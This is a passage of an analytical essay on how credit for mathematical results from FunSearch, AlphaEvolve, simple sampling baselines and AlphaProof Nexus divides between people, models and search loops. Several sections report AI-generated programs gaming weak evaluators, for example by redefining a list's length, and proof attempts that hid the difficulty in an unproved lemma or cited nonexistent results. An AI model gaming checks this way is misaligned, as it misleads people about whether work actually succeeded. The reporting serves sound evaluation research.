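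This shows that the solution was simple, but not that people would have found it without FunSearch. Herrmann and Pallez found the principle by studying how the evolved rules behaved, and they concede that knowing a better rule existed may have helped. Their stronger objection is that FunSearch had trained on examples from the distribution it would face, while best fit, the rule it was compared with, is a general one that ignores the distribution of item sizes. Romera-Paredes and colleagues called these distributions "well-studied", but Herrmann and Pallez found no earlier attempt to design a rule specifically for them. Beating best fit on them was therefore weaker evidence of a discovery than beating a cap set record that specialists had tried to improve.

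Sim, Renau and Hart (2025), in *Beyond the Hype*, tested how specialized the rules were, using 6,064 problems from 12 datasets. Best fit came first overall and one of FunSearch's rules came second. FunSearch's Weibull rule came last of ten, with almost twenty times the excess of best fit. The evolved rules still did best on the kinds of problem used to train them, which is consistent with the original results. FunSearch had therefore found good rules for particular conditions, but not a general replacement for best fit.

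The Weibull rule was also much harder to read than the program that revealed the symmetry. For no obvious reason, it subtracts the score of the previous bin in the list from each bin's score. Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to find that it avoided gaps below about 20, a number that appears nowhere in the code. The claim that FunSearch's programs help people understand a problem was true of the admissible sets but not of all its output.

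### The announcement in December 2023

In *FunSearch*, DeepMind's blog post about the work, Fawzi and Romera Paredes (2023) called it "the first time a new discovery has been made for challenging open problems" using language models. The *Nature* abstract made the more careful claim that the work showed such discoveries were possible. Both versions credit people using a model, and the evidence supports that. The 512-point cap set was new, and anyone can check it.

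The post also said that FunSearch's results marked the largest increase in cap set size in 20 years, but the paper made this claim about the lower bound on the capacity. The record size in eight dimensions rose by about 3%, and most of the gain in the capacity bound came after researchers had found the symmetry. A reader of the post could easily think that the program had achieved the 20-year advance alone by finding bigger sets.

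The post disclosed much of the human work. It said that users wrote the evaluator and a starting program, and that the team had noticed symmetries and used them to refine the problem. It left out the paper's finding that 4 of 140 runs succeeded. It also promoted the bin-packing rules as useful for data centres, although the team had tested them only on simulated data and standard benchmarks.

Some of the press went further, and Davis quotes *Technology Review* as reporting that DeepMind had used a language model to "crack a famous unsolved problem in pure mathematics". FunSearch had improved two lower bounds, but the problem remained unsolved. Nobody had shown that 512 was the maximum in eight dimensions, and the capacity could still be anywhere from 2.2202 to 2.756, an upper bound that Ellenberg and Dion Gijswijt had published in 2017.

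## AlphaEvolve and the mathematicians who set up its problems

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, is FunSearch's successor and uses the same kind of search loop. A diagram in *AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) shows the human defining "What?" and AlphaEvolve figuring out "How?". The human supplies an evaluator, a starting program and, optionally, background knowledge. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve*, the starting code should already work but still need optimizing. This division describes the software's inputs fairly, but in the best-documented cases mathematicians also supplied some of the "how".

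### What changed from FunSearch

The table is a shortened version of a comparison by Novikov and colleagues. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), including Terence Tao, reprinted the comparison in their follow-up study, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*.

| | FunSearch | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|
| What the model rewrites | One function, up to 10–20 lines | A whole file, up to hundreds of lines |
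| Time to evaluate one program | Up to 20 minutes on one processor | Hours, in parallel, on specialized chips |
| Samples from the model | Millions | Thousands |
| Benefit from a stronger model | None | Yes |
| Content of the prompt | Earlier programs | Earlier programs, feedback and background material |

AlphaEvolve's users mark the blocks of code that the model may change, and these can include the entire search method. The model can therefore contribute ideas that a fixed skeleton like FunSearch's would rule out.

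The fall from millions of samples to thousands overstates the model's gain in efficiency, because some of the work has moved into the programs it writes. Novikov and colleagues consider it feasible to spend around 100 hours of computing on evaluating a single program. For many of their mathematical problems, the programs were themselves search procedures.

Georgiev and colleagues call this search mode. If the mathematician with 30 circles used it, the harness would give each program the best arrangement so far and a fixed time, say 100 seconds, to improve it. The program could nudge circles at random or run a standard optimizer, and might try millions of arrangements on its own. Its score would be the radius of the circles in its best arrangement. Programs that make large changes tend to do well early in a run, and programs that fine-tune take over later. A record can therefore come from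 a chain of programs, and the last one might find nothing notable if it started from scratch.

In generalizer mode, the model has to write a program that gives a good construction for any size $n$, and the evaluator tests it on many sizes. This is harder, but people have a better chance of turning the result into a formula and proving something about it. Georgiev and colleagues got more general programs when they showed AlphaEvolve its earlier solutions only for small $n$.

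People choose the mode, which defines the search space, and their choice affects the results. Georgiev and colleagues found that asking for a search procedure worked much better than asking for the construction directly.

### Sixty-seven problems

Georgiev and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems from analysis, combinatorics, geometry and number theory. It matched the best known result on most of them, improved on several and fell short on others. Novikov and colleagues had already tested it on more than 50 problems, where it matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%.

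These rates are for problems that suited the system. Most of the 67 could be restated as a search for an object that maximizes or minimizes some number. Often the system was suited to only half of the problem, because finding a construction does not prove that no better one exists. When the candidates were functions, people first had to reduce them to a finite list of numbers. Tao and Javier Gómez-Serrano had suggested most of the open problems behind the white paper's new mathematical constructions and advised on how to formulate them.

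Within this range, AlphaEvolve needed little preparation. Setting up a problem usually took up to a few hours, and Georgiev and colleagues expect that a conventional approach without existing code would have taken much longer. They give no timed comparison, and the few hours don't include their earlier experience with AlphaEvolve, which they write made them better at prompting it.

The study also partly answers Tao's complaint that people announce successes and leave out failures, since it covers every problem the team tried, including those they attempted only briefly. The team concludes that AlphaEvolve is good at finding constructions that were within reach of current mathematics but would have taken people too much time and effort. They think it is probably the wrong tool for problems that need a deep new insight.

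Google also used AlphaEvolve on its own infrastructure. One task was to assign computing jobs to machines, a version of bin packing with two resources, processor time and memory. People supplied a simulator based on past workloads, the existing rule, and a scheduler that offered only machines able to take the job. AlphaEvolve found a short formula for ranking the machines. Once in use, the formula recovered an average of 0.7% of Google's computing capacity. This is better evidence of practical value than FunSearch's bin-packing rules provided, because Google measured the effect in its working data centres.

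Another engineering result shows why credit also depends on what would have happened otherwise. AlphaEvolve removed some unnecessary bits from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. Novikov and colleagues call this Gemini's first direct contribution to such circuits, but add that other design tools independently found the same improvement later in the process. The finished chip would probably have been the same without AlphaEvolve.

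### Weak verifiers and expert advice

Georgiev and colleagues found that the choice of verifier strongly affected what AlphaEvolve discovered. One problem was to arrange cylinders so that they all touch one another. A verifier that counted touching cylinders would have given no credit for a near miss. A score based on the distances between cylinders let the search improve in small steps, which made it faster and more successful.

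They also saw programs exploit weak verifiers. Some rules apply to infinitely many points, but a verifier can test only a finite number. For example, $-\sin^2(\pi x)$ is zero at every whole number and negative everywhere else, so a verifier that checked only whole numbers would accept it as a function that is never negative. Other programs exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in the experimental set-up.

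Designing a sound verifier can require mathematical judgement. The answers to Bérczi's combinatorial problems do not depend on how the objects are labelled, but a program can score well by exploiting the labels in its test cases. His evaluators therefore typically scrambled the labels in each case several times and used the worst result, or something close to it. They also rewarded partial progress, because without a smooth score the search tended to stagnate or find loopholes.

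Georgiev and colleagues also report that AlphaEvolve always performed much better when the user was an expert on the problem, and that insightful advice in the prompt almost always led to significantly better results. They base this on their experience using the system, and experts may also have written better verifiers, so it does not show how much the advice alone helped.

One of their experiments, on Nikodym sets in a grid of $q \times q$ points, came closer to doing that. Arithmetic on the grid wraps around as it does on a clock, or follows a more elaborate version of that rule. A set is a Nikodym set if every point of the grid has a line through it whose other points all belong to the set. The aim is to leave out as many points as possible. When $q$ is a perfect square, mathematicians already knew how to leave out about $q^{3/2}$ points.

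Without a hint, AlphaEvolve left out only on the order of $q \log q$ points. The researchers then reran the experiment and told it that a construction leaving out about $q^{3/2}$ was possible. It immediately left out a constant fraction of that number, and eventually matched the known result. For $q = 10{,}201$, $q \log q$ is about 94,000 and $q^{3/2}$ is about 1.03 million. The hint gave only the size of the answer, with no method. On an open problem, a mathematician can at best guess what size is achievable, so success with this kind of hint overstates what the system would do on a new question.

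### Stronger models and better structures

To test the model's contribution, Georgiev and colleagues compared an expensive model with a cheap one on an autocorrelation inequality, a simple problem whose candidates are quick to score. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls, based on 50 runs with it and 20 with the expensive one. But its input cost roughly a fifteenth as much and its output a thirtieth, so it was still much cheaper overall, and it beat the published bound for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, the cheap model could not reach the most elaborate constructions. The stronger model therefore deserves more credit there than on the autocorrelation problem, where many models might have succeeded.

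However, runs that used only strong, expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally used a weaker, cheaper one as well. The researchers suggest that the weaker model adds variety to the search.

Novikov and colleagues ran ablations on two tasks, matrix multiplication and the kissing number problem, which asks how many equal spheres can touch a central one. On both tasks, results got worse when they removed the background material from the prompt. They also got worse when the loop kept giving the model the original program instead of building on earlier improvements. On matrix multiplication alone, the team tried three further changes:

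- using only a small model
- allowing changes to one function instead of the whole file
- stopping the model from writing some of its own instructions

Each of these ablations also hurt the results. Google DeepMind (2025) had described its two models as complementary in the announcement, with Gemini Flash providing breadth and Gemini Pro providing depth. The small-model ablation supports using more than a small model alone.

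These tests used three runs per setting and combined the results across several targets, so they are better evidence that a component helped than of how much credit each component deserves. They also left most of the human contribution in place. Only the version without background material removed problem-specific knowledge, and no version replaced the evaluator, the starting program or the formulation of the problem.

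Later work varied the structure people gave to the program. AlphaEvolve's users might ask for a complete optimizer, but in *ImprovEvolve*, Kravatskiy, Khrulkov and Oseledets (2026) asked the model for three separate functions, one to create a starting arrangement, one to improve an arrangement and one to disturb it. A fixed loop, based on a technique from 1997, then alternates between disturbing and improving.

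Kravatskiy and colleagues tested this on packing 11 regular hexagons of side 1 into the smallest possible larger hexagon. The best human packing had a side of 3.9434, which AlphaEvolve had reduced to 3.9301. Using an open-source search system with the same evolutionary settings and time limits, they got 3.9296 when the model wrote one complete program and 3.9245 when it wrote the three functions. The complete program also produced overlapping hexagons when they tried it on 12, while the three functions worked for other numbers of hexagons. The human-designed structure therefore helped, but it reduced the side only slightly, and the large difference was in whether the code worked for other numbers of hexagons.

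Their paper also cites a better packing than AlphaEvolve's, 3.9249, found with conventional commercial solvers. This fits Georgiev and colleagues' concession that human experts could probably have matched some of AlphaEvolve's improvements with traditional methods. *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

Some later records combine several contributions. On another autocorrelation inequality, ImprovEvolve's program reached 0.9512 by itself, below AlphaEvolve's 0.96102. After an expert modified it to start from AlphaEvolve's solution, it reached a record 0.96258.

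### The 48-multiplication algorithm

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The ordinary method takes 64. In 1969, Volker Strassen showed how to multiply 2-by-2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. His method applies twice to 4-by-4 matrices, once to the matrices as 2-by-2 grids of blocks and again to the blocks, for a total of $7 \times 7 = 49$ multiplications.

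Saving one multiplication matters because the method can be repeated on larger matrices. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, it applies at five levels, which multiplies the total number of multiplications by $(48/49)^5$, a reduction of about 10%. This count excludes additions, which also take time.

People had long known how to turn the search for such algorithms into an optimization problem. Matrix multiplication corresponds to a fixed three-dimensional array of numbers, $T$, and the task is to write it as a sum of simple pieces:

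$$T = \sum_{i=1}^{r} a_i \otimes b_i \otimes c_i$$

Each piece is built from three lists of numbers, and $r$ is the number of multiplications. AlphaEvolve improved a program that searched for the 48 pieces, rather than searching for them directly.

People supplied the first version of that program, a standard numerical optimizer. The evaluator recorded the smallest $r$ the program reached and how often it did so from different random starts. To ensure exact answers, the evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest integer or half-integer, and the prompt asked the model to encourage solutions close to such values. The code that Novikov and colleagues print shows that the starting program already used complex numbers, so the model did not have to introduce them.

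The model's changes were still substantial. Over 15 successive edits, it changed the optimizer, added random noise and clipped large values. It also wrote a penalty that pushes entries towards whole numbers or half-integers, with a weight that varies during the run. The prompt included a request for solutions of this kind, but the method for getting them came from the model. For some other matrix sizes, the researchers improved the results further by putting their own ideas into the starting program. In total, AlphaEvolve improved on the best known algorithm for 14 sizes.

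Novikov and colleagues call the 48-multiplication algorithm the first improvement on Strassen's in 56 years "in this setting". The qualification is important because in 2022 another DeepMind system had found an algorithm with 47 multiplications for arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Novikov and colleagues also mention methods with fewer than 49 multiplications that cannot be applied recursively to larger matrices.

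Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, add in a footnote that someone had previously announced a similar result, which makes AlphaEvolve's priority less clear. They found a change of coordinates that turns AlphaEvolve's algorithm, which uses complex numbers, into an equivalent one that uses only fractions and still takes 48 multiplications. The new version works in many more kinds of arithmetic, though not where 1 + 1 = 0. *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices* (2026) presents a version with better numerical accuracy.

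### Kakeya sets, from construction to formal proof

Georgiev and colleagues also connected AlphaEvolve to two other Google systems, Deep Think, which reasons at length in ordinary language, and AlphaProof, which writes proofs in Lean. They used all three to study Kakeya sets, which are sets of points that contain a line in every direction. The points come from a three-dimensional grid whose coordinates run from 0 to $p-1$, where $p$ is a prime number and arithmetic wraps around at $p$. The aim is to use as few points as possible.

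The researchers chose generalizer mode and had the evaluator average the relative size of the sets over many large primes. For primes that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, AlphaEvolve found a construction with at most

$$\tfrac{1}{4}p^3 + \tfrac{7}{8}p^2 - \tfrac{1}{8}$$

points. For $p = 5$, this gives 53 of the 125 points in the grid. The best earlier bound had the same first two terms and an unspecified remainder that grows no faster than $p$, so the new construction was a slight refinement.

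The researchers then asked Deep Think for an exact formula for the size of the set, and it produced one with a proof. They checked the formula against sizes they had computed for several primes. In one case they also gave the proof to AlphaProof, which turned it into a complete Lean proof. This worked only because the original proof was fairly elementary and Lean's mathematical library contained everything it needed. AI systems produced the construction, the proof and the formal version, while people chose the problem, designed the score, passed results between the systems and tested the formula.

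In four dimensions, people had to do more. Deep Think's proof involved elliptic curves and was too difficult for AlphaProof. The set also had no exact size formula to test against computed values, so the researchers checked the proof by hand, as they did in five dimensions. When they compared the four-dimensional construction with the literature, they found that, up to trivial changes of variable, it matched an earlier one except on a three-dimensional part of the grid. They had not given AlphaEvolve the earlier paper, but the model could have learned about it in training.

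People contributed most to the result on Nikodym sets in three dimensions. AlphaEvolve proposed a promising construction from complicated surfaces, which Deep Think struggled to analyse. The researchers simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability and found a better one, which also improved on the best known construction. Tao wrote up the proof in a separate paper.

### How mathematicians used it

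Most of these accounts come from people who helped develop AlphaEvolve or worked closely with its developers. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026) studied 11 outside mathematicians who used AlphaEvolve for three months on problems of their choice. The participants ran more than 2,300 experiments, about 200 each, and published several papers. Bäuerle and colleagues work at Google DeepMind and designed the interface they were testing, but their conclusions draw on usage logs as well as interviews.

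The participants rarely ran just one experiment on a problem. They usually started with a rough description, ran a short test, looked at the output and changed the set-up. One participant's record for a single problem shows a series of brief runs, then runs lasting several days. Users could accumulate dozens of slightly different experiments and had trouble telling them apart. A published construction may therefore depend on many earlier attempts, from which its author learned what to ask for.

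Much of this work went into designing the score. One participant wanted to slice every edge in a geometric problem with as few flat cuts as possible. A member of the AlphaEvolve team explained that the search was failing because the score didn't show which attempts were closer to a solution. They discussed rewarding partial solutions, but the participant warned that slicing 99% of the edges was a very different problem from slicing them all. The team member suggested a high penalty for each missing edge, so that the search could pass through incomplete solutions while still favouring complete ones. The exchange combined the participant's knowledge of the mathematics with the team member's knowledge of how AlphaEvolve behaves.

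Participants also kept finding loopholes. In one experiment, a program fooled the evaluator by creating a new type of list and redefining its length. Another participant said that when an experiment seemed to be going well, it was often cheating. Participants therefore spent some of their time on an experiment checking whether its progress was real.

AI also helped with the set-up, as it had for Bérczi. An assistant drafted the starting program and evaluator from a participant's description, and another checked them for common loopholes. One participant said that they would never have got anywhere if they had had to write the code themselves. The AlphaEvolve team had written advice from its own experience into the assistants' prompts, so some expertise that people once had to supply for each problem had become part of a reusable harness. In internal tests, the drafts were not always right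 the first time. One participant also complained that asking for a change to one function sometimes destroyed the rest of the evaluator.

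## Simple sampling tested against AlphaEvolve-style search

AlphaEvolve's developers tested parts of its search loop by removing them one at a time. Gideoni and colleagues replaced the whole loop with two simple procedures, which they tried on nine mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve white paper.

### Two baselines on the same budget

A baseline is a simple method that a more elaborate one should beat. In the first baseline, independent sampling, the harness sends the model the same prompt about 2,000 times, so no program the model writes influences another. The harness runs every program and keeps the best result.

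The second baseline, sequential conditioned sampling, shows the model some of its earlier programs. The model first writes a batch of 20. For each later program, the harness picks three at random from the previous batch, excluding any that crashed, and adds them to the prompt with their scores. After ten batches it starts again from scratch. The choice of programs doesn't depend on their scores, whereas FunSearch and AlphaEvolve favour high scorers.

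AlphaEvolve's code is not public, so the team ran the direct comparison against ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system of the same kind. All three methods used Google's Gemini 2.5 models and prompts that contained little beyond the problem itself. Each method had a budget of $20 per problem for model calls, enough for 500 to 800 steps of ShinkaEvolve. The team adjusted ShinkaEvolve's settings because the defaults weren't competitive, and ShinkaEvolve's first author helped with the runs, so the system probably got a fair test.

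| Problem | Better | Before AlphaEvolve | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| First autocorrelation inequality | Lower | 1.5098 | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality | Higher | 0.8892 | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3523 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Erdős's minimum overlap | Lower | 0.380927 | 0.380924 | 0.3810 | 0.3811 | 0.3812 |
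| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1447 | 1.1584 | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 |
| Distance ratio, 16 points | Lower | 12.890 | 12.88926 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 | 12.88923 |
| Heilbronn triangles, 11 points | Higher | 0.036 | 0.0365 | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions | Higher | 592 | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |
| Circle packing, 26 circles | Higher | 2.634 | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |

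Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems and AlphaEvolve on four. Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four and AlphaEvolve on two. On the four problems where sequential sampling matched or beat AlphaEvolve, it either tied or led by a margin in the fifth decimal place.

It would be a mistake to conclude that sequential sampling is better than ShinkaEvolve. Their average ranks were almost identical, at 1.83 and 1.89, and the team could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Luck also affects the baselines. If $c$ of $n$ sampled programs reach a target, and the budget pays for only $k$ programs, the chance of getting at least one of the successful ones is

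$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

If only one of 2,000 programs succeeds and the budget covers 1,500, a random draw of 1,500 from that pool has a 75% chance of including the success. A tie could therefore depend on one lucky program that another such draw would miss a quarter of the time.

The counts have also changed between versions of the study. The earlier workshop version, *Random Baselines for Simple Code Problems are Competitive with Code Evolution* by Gideoni, Tang and colleagues, reported that random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of the nine problems. In the later version, independent sampling does so on four. Both versions found simple sampling competitive, which matters more than the exact score.

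### How a tie changes the credit

Suppose a result $S$ depends on the model $M$, the formulation $F$ (the search space, evaluator and prompt) and the search loop $L$. A baseline replaces $L$ with a simpler loop $L_0$ and leaves the rest alone. A tie means that

$$S(M,F,L)\approx S(M,F,L_0)$$

The elaborate loop therefore added little for that model and formulation, and its designers deserve less credit for the result. But both methods used the same model $M$ and formulation $F$, so the tie doesn't show how to divide the remaining credit between them. The model may have supplied the key idea, or the formulation may have left so little to find that many models would have succeeded. Separating the two requires testing a weaker model on the same formulation or the same model on a different one.

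Independent sampling is still a search, because the harness collects 2,000 programs, the evaluator scores them all, and many of the programs run their own searches for up to five minutes. A tie therefore doesn't show that the model could have found the answer in one attempt. It is also weak evidence about harder problems if every method has reached the best value that the formulation allows, as may have happened on the uncertainty inequality and the distance ratio.

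None of this makes AlphaEvolve's records less valid. Gideoni and colleagues point out that the white paper contributes both a search method and a set of discoveries, and that a discovery doesn't by itself show that the method behind it was better than the alternatives.

Records of these loops suggest why simple sampling can keep up. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 121 runs of four systems, including ShinkaEvolve, each 100 steps long. On the mathematical problems, the best program was typically only six generations away from the starting one, and most steps went into branches that contributed nothing to it. About 30% of the lines the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier. The most common edit adjusted a numerical setting, although structural changes were more likely to raise a program's score. If six generations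 usually suffice, the ten batches of a sequential sampling run could plausibly get as far, though the loop might still have helped by selecting which six generations to build on.

### Hints that helped one system and hurt others

Gideoni and colleagues also varied the human advice, using the circle-packing problem, where the goal is to fit 26 circles of any size into a unit square with the largest possible sum of radii. The best sum any method found was 2.63598.

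ShinkaEvolve normally starts from a program that arranges the circles in rings, and its prompt includes expert hints about what good and bad packings tend to look like. With both the starting program and the hints, it reached a total of 2.63598 in all three runs. With the same program but no hints, it reached that total in one of three runs. Six runs are very few, and if the hints made no difference, the four successes would still split three to one in their favour by chance one time in five.

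In a third set of runs, however, ShinkaEvolve started from a crude program that placed tiny circles at fixed points, and it reached 2.63598 in all three runs without the hints. Apparently the rings had steered the search towards poor packings, and the hints had steered it back. Some of the expert advice may therefore have made up for an earlier human choice, so it would be wrong to count all of it as help the model needed.

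Independent sampling could also use expert knowledge. Its prompt normally gave the model a function for checking whether a packing was valid. When the team added a function that computed the largest possible radii for given centres, 1,000 samples were enough to reach 2.63598. But ShinkaEvolve's own expert prompt made both baselines worse, lowering independent sampling from 2.632 to 2.626 and sequential sampling from 2.6359 to 2.621. Gideoni and colleagues suspect that someone wrote that prompt after seeing ShinkaEvolve's mistakes, which would make its advice partly specific to that system.

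This makes it hard to assign credit for hints. If two systems run with their own default prompts, the comparison also covers the prompts, but giving both the same expert prompt can favour the system it was written for. Gideoni and colleagues therefore used minimal prompts in the main comparison.

Huang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design*, found a similar effect for code. The example code and its accompanying instructions influenced the optimization programs that models wrote more than any other part of the prompt. The researchers then gave models established algorithms as examples and used about the simplest loop possible, in which the model writes a variation of the current program and the better of the two is kept. This method had the best average rank in five of six settings against six other methods, some with much more elaborate loops.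 Because the strong examples were part of the method, this result doesn't isolate the effect of the loop.

### A better formulation of the uncertainty inequality

The uncertainty inequality provides the clearest evidence for the value of human formulation. It concerns a function $f$ and its Fourier transform $\hat f$, which describes the same function as a mixture of waves. Let $A(f)$ be the smallest distance from zero beyond which $f$ is never negative. If $f$ is symmetric about zero and neither $f$ nor $\hat f$ is positive at zero, then $A(f)A(\hat f)$ cannot fall below some constant $C$. Any such function gives an upper bound on $C$, and smaller upper bounds are better.

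In 2017, three mathematicians looked for good functions of the form

$$f(x)=\sum_{n=0}^{N}\alpha_n H_{4n}(\sqrt{2\pi}\,x)\,e^{-\pi x^2}$$

where each $H_{4n}$ is a known polynomial of degree $4n$ and the numbers $\alpha_n$ are free to choose, as long as $f(0)=0$. These functions equal their own Fourier transforms, so the bound is just $A(f)^2$. The mathematicians stopped at $N=3$, chose the coefficients numerically and got 0.3523. Novikov and colleagues kept the same form, and AlphaEvolve found slightly better coefficients, which gave 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3521 too.

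Gideoni and colleagues then extended the sum to $N=7$, which allows a larger class of functions. They also rescaled the polynomials, because the leading coefficient of $H_{28}$ is $2^{28}$, about 268 million, and numbers that large make the calculation unstable. With this new formulation and the same budget, all three methods reached 0.3482.

The two gains are

$$0.3523-0.3521=0.0002 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.3521-0.3482=0.0039$$

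The second is about 20 times the first. The published values have only four decimal places, so the true ratio could be between about 13 and 40, but the formulation has a much larger effect across that range.

Changing the formulation made a clear difference to every search, but changing the search made no difference under either formulation. This doesn't justify giving people 95% of the credit, because the larger gain came from the new formulation together with the search that chose its coefficients. The problem was also favourable to the argument, since the search had only a handful of numbers to set and the mathematicians had already come close to the best values for $N=3$.

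Adding more terms to a sum isn't a deep idea, and a good model might well suggest it. The systems couldn't, because people had fixed the number of terms before the search began. People get some of the credit for formulation because the harness left those decisions to them.

The team also made three other problems harder by shrinking the search space, and the methods again finished level or nearly so. When no circle could have a radius above 0.1, for instance, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines all scored 2.514. Lower scores are unsurprising here, since a restriction like this can never improve the best possible answer. The choice of search space also comes up when mathematicians use AlphaEvolve. According to Bäuerle and colleagues, a natural request, such as one for a new lower bound on the kissing number in 24 dimensions, often doesn't suit the way AlphaEvolve finds solutions.

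### Where AlphaEvolve stayed ahead

AlphaEvolve outperformed both baselines on five of the nine problems. On those five, neither baseline reached the record set before AlphaEvolve.

The gaps were widest on two problems. AlphaEvolve reached 593 on the kissing number problem in 11 dimensions, while both baselines stopped at 438. On the sums and differences problem, which compares the number of different sums and differences that sets of whole numbers produce, AlphaEvolve reached 1.1584. The better baseline reached 1.1237, below the earlier human result of 1.1447.

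A larger budget is one possible explanation. AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown, but Gideoni and colleagues think it was probably much higher than theirs. However, Georgiev and colleagues report beating a published autocorrelation bound with AlphaEvolve for a few dollars, so a large budget may not always have been necessary. AlphaEvolve's prompts may also have contained more mathematical knowledge.

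The search loop may also have helped. In search mode, AlphaEvolve passes the best construction from program to program, and Novikov and colleagues call this chain of specialized programs crucial to beating the records. Sequential sampling passed on code and scores but not constructions, and it gave each program at most 300 seconds, while AlphaEvolve's might get 1,000. An arrangement of 593 spheres could easily need more work than that. In AlphaEvolve's own ablation, kissing-number results got worse when the loop stopped building on earlier programs. But ShinkaEvolve, which also has an elaborate loop, found only 402 spheres on the $20 budget, so such a loop was not enough on its own.

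These explanations are hard to separate without running the baselines with AlphaEvolve's budget and prompts, or running AlphaEvolve for $20. If a cheap method ties an expensive one, that is strong evidence that the expensive one isn't needed, but a loss is much weaker evidence that the expensive method's design was responsible, because its budget may have been. The choice of problems also favours AlphaEvolve, which had set a new record on all nine. On the much larger group where it only equalled the best known result, simple sampling would probably have tied more often.

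The loop may matter more when the model is weaker. *CodeEvolve* tested its components with Qwen3-Coder-30B, a fairly small open model. For packing 32 circles, only the full system beat AlphaEvolve's result. For 26 circles, a plainer evolutionary loop matched the full system but needed more than twice as many evaluations. Showing the model other solutions was especially useful, and sequential sampling also does this. The two studies are therefore compatible, although they differ in too many ways to tell whether the choice of model explains their different results.

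### Agents, Kaggle and programming contests

Gideoni and colleagues repeated the comparison on three other kinds of task. One was to design an agent that answers mathematics competition questions using up to ten calls to a small model. The automated methods, including independent sampling, chose designs that scored more than 10% lower on the next year's questions. A hand-made agent that asked the same question several times and took the most common answer scored only about 5% lower and did better overall. The searches had tested each design on about 100 questions, too few to tell a good design from a lucky one. With more careful testing, independent sampling found a design about as good as a majority vote over ten answers.

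Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for machine-learning competitions, on six of ten such competitions from Kaggle, while independent sampling beat it on only two. Each competition had a 24-hour limit. Both baselines needed an extra step that fed error messages back to the model until the code ran, so one part of a more elaborate harness was clearly necessary here.

Both baselines beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming problems from ALE-Bench, with each method generating 50 programs per problem. These scores come from the public tests, which can mislead. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored their own runs on hidden tests, ShinkaEvolve's hidden rating on one problem had fallen by 1,610 points while its public score had risen.

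### A plain loop for formal proofs

Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, made a similar comparison but spent much more money per problem. Their Google DeepMind system, AlphaProof Nexus, starts from a theorem stated in Lean with its proof left blank. The full version keeps a shared population of unfinished proofs, much as AlphaEvolve keeps a population of programs. Lean can only check whether a proof is complete, not how close it is, so a cheaper model ranks the unfinished proofs by how promising they look. The full version can also pass individual steps to AlphaProof.

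The team ran it on 353 open problems from a catalogue of questions posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators. It solved nine, for a few hundred dollars each, including two that had been open for 56 years. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the Online Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences.

The basic version has neither the shared population nor AlphaProof. A model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, edits the proof, reads Lean's error messages and tries again. If an attempt fails, the model leaves notes for the next one. Several copies run in parallel and share nothing. When the team later tried the basic version on the nine solved problems, it solved all of them. On six problems the team compared closely, the full version was two to five times cheaper on two hard ones and about twice as expensive on the other four.

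This study also varied the model, which Gideoni and colleagues did not. The basic version solved none of the nine with either of two smaller Gemini models, and AlphaProof on its own also solved none. The evolutionary search deserves less credit because the basic and full versions tied, and the smaller models' failure is good reason to give more credit to the larger model.

The team tested the basic version only on the nine problems, out of 353, that the full version had already solved. The study therefore doesn't show which of the other 344 the basic version would have solved, or how much it would have cost to find nine solvable problems among the 353 with it. Choosing the problems this way favoured the full version, which makes the basic version's perfect score more impressive.

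The result surprised Tsoukalas and colleagues. When they planned the project, simple loops did poorly on competition problems, and they attribute the improvement since then partly to better models. This looks like absorption, although they didn't run the basic version with older large models. They expect the full version's remaining advantage to shrink as models improve. *OEIS Open* (2026), a later test on conjectures from the same encyclopedia, uses a deliberately simple loop with mathematical software and a typical spending limit of $50 per conjecture.

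Gideoni and colleagues cite the proof results as evidence that their own findings hold with larger budgets. The results only partly support this, because the basic version gets detailed feedback from Lean after every edit and independent sampling gets none. Lean's feedback contributes a great deal here. In many of the best failed attempts, the model had moved the whole difficulty into an unproved lemma that restated the theorem, or had relied on "established" results that didn't exist. A prompt telling the model not to hide the difficulty this way didn't stop it.

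People still had to get the statements right. Two of the Erdős problems used the word "density" without specifying which of several definitions applied. The system found proofs for one definition, and after people corrected the statements to use another, it solved those too. For the integer sequences, a Gemini model translated the statements into Lean, and the system had to prove that each definition gave the right first few terms before it attempted the conjecture. People then reviewed the results.

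One problem came from a list by the mathematician Ben Green. The system first solved a version about real-valued functions, but Green explained that he had meant complex-valued ones, and the system couldn't immediately settle that version. Numerical calculations then suggested a counterexample. The team wrote a Lean statement that it was a counterexample, and the system proved the statement. With a simpler search loop, Green's clarification and the team's new statement would still have been necessary.

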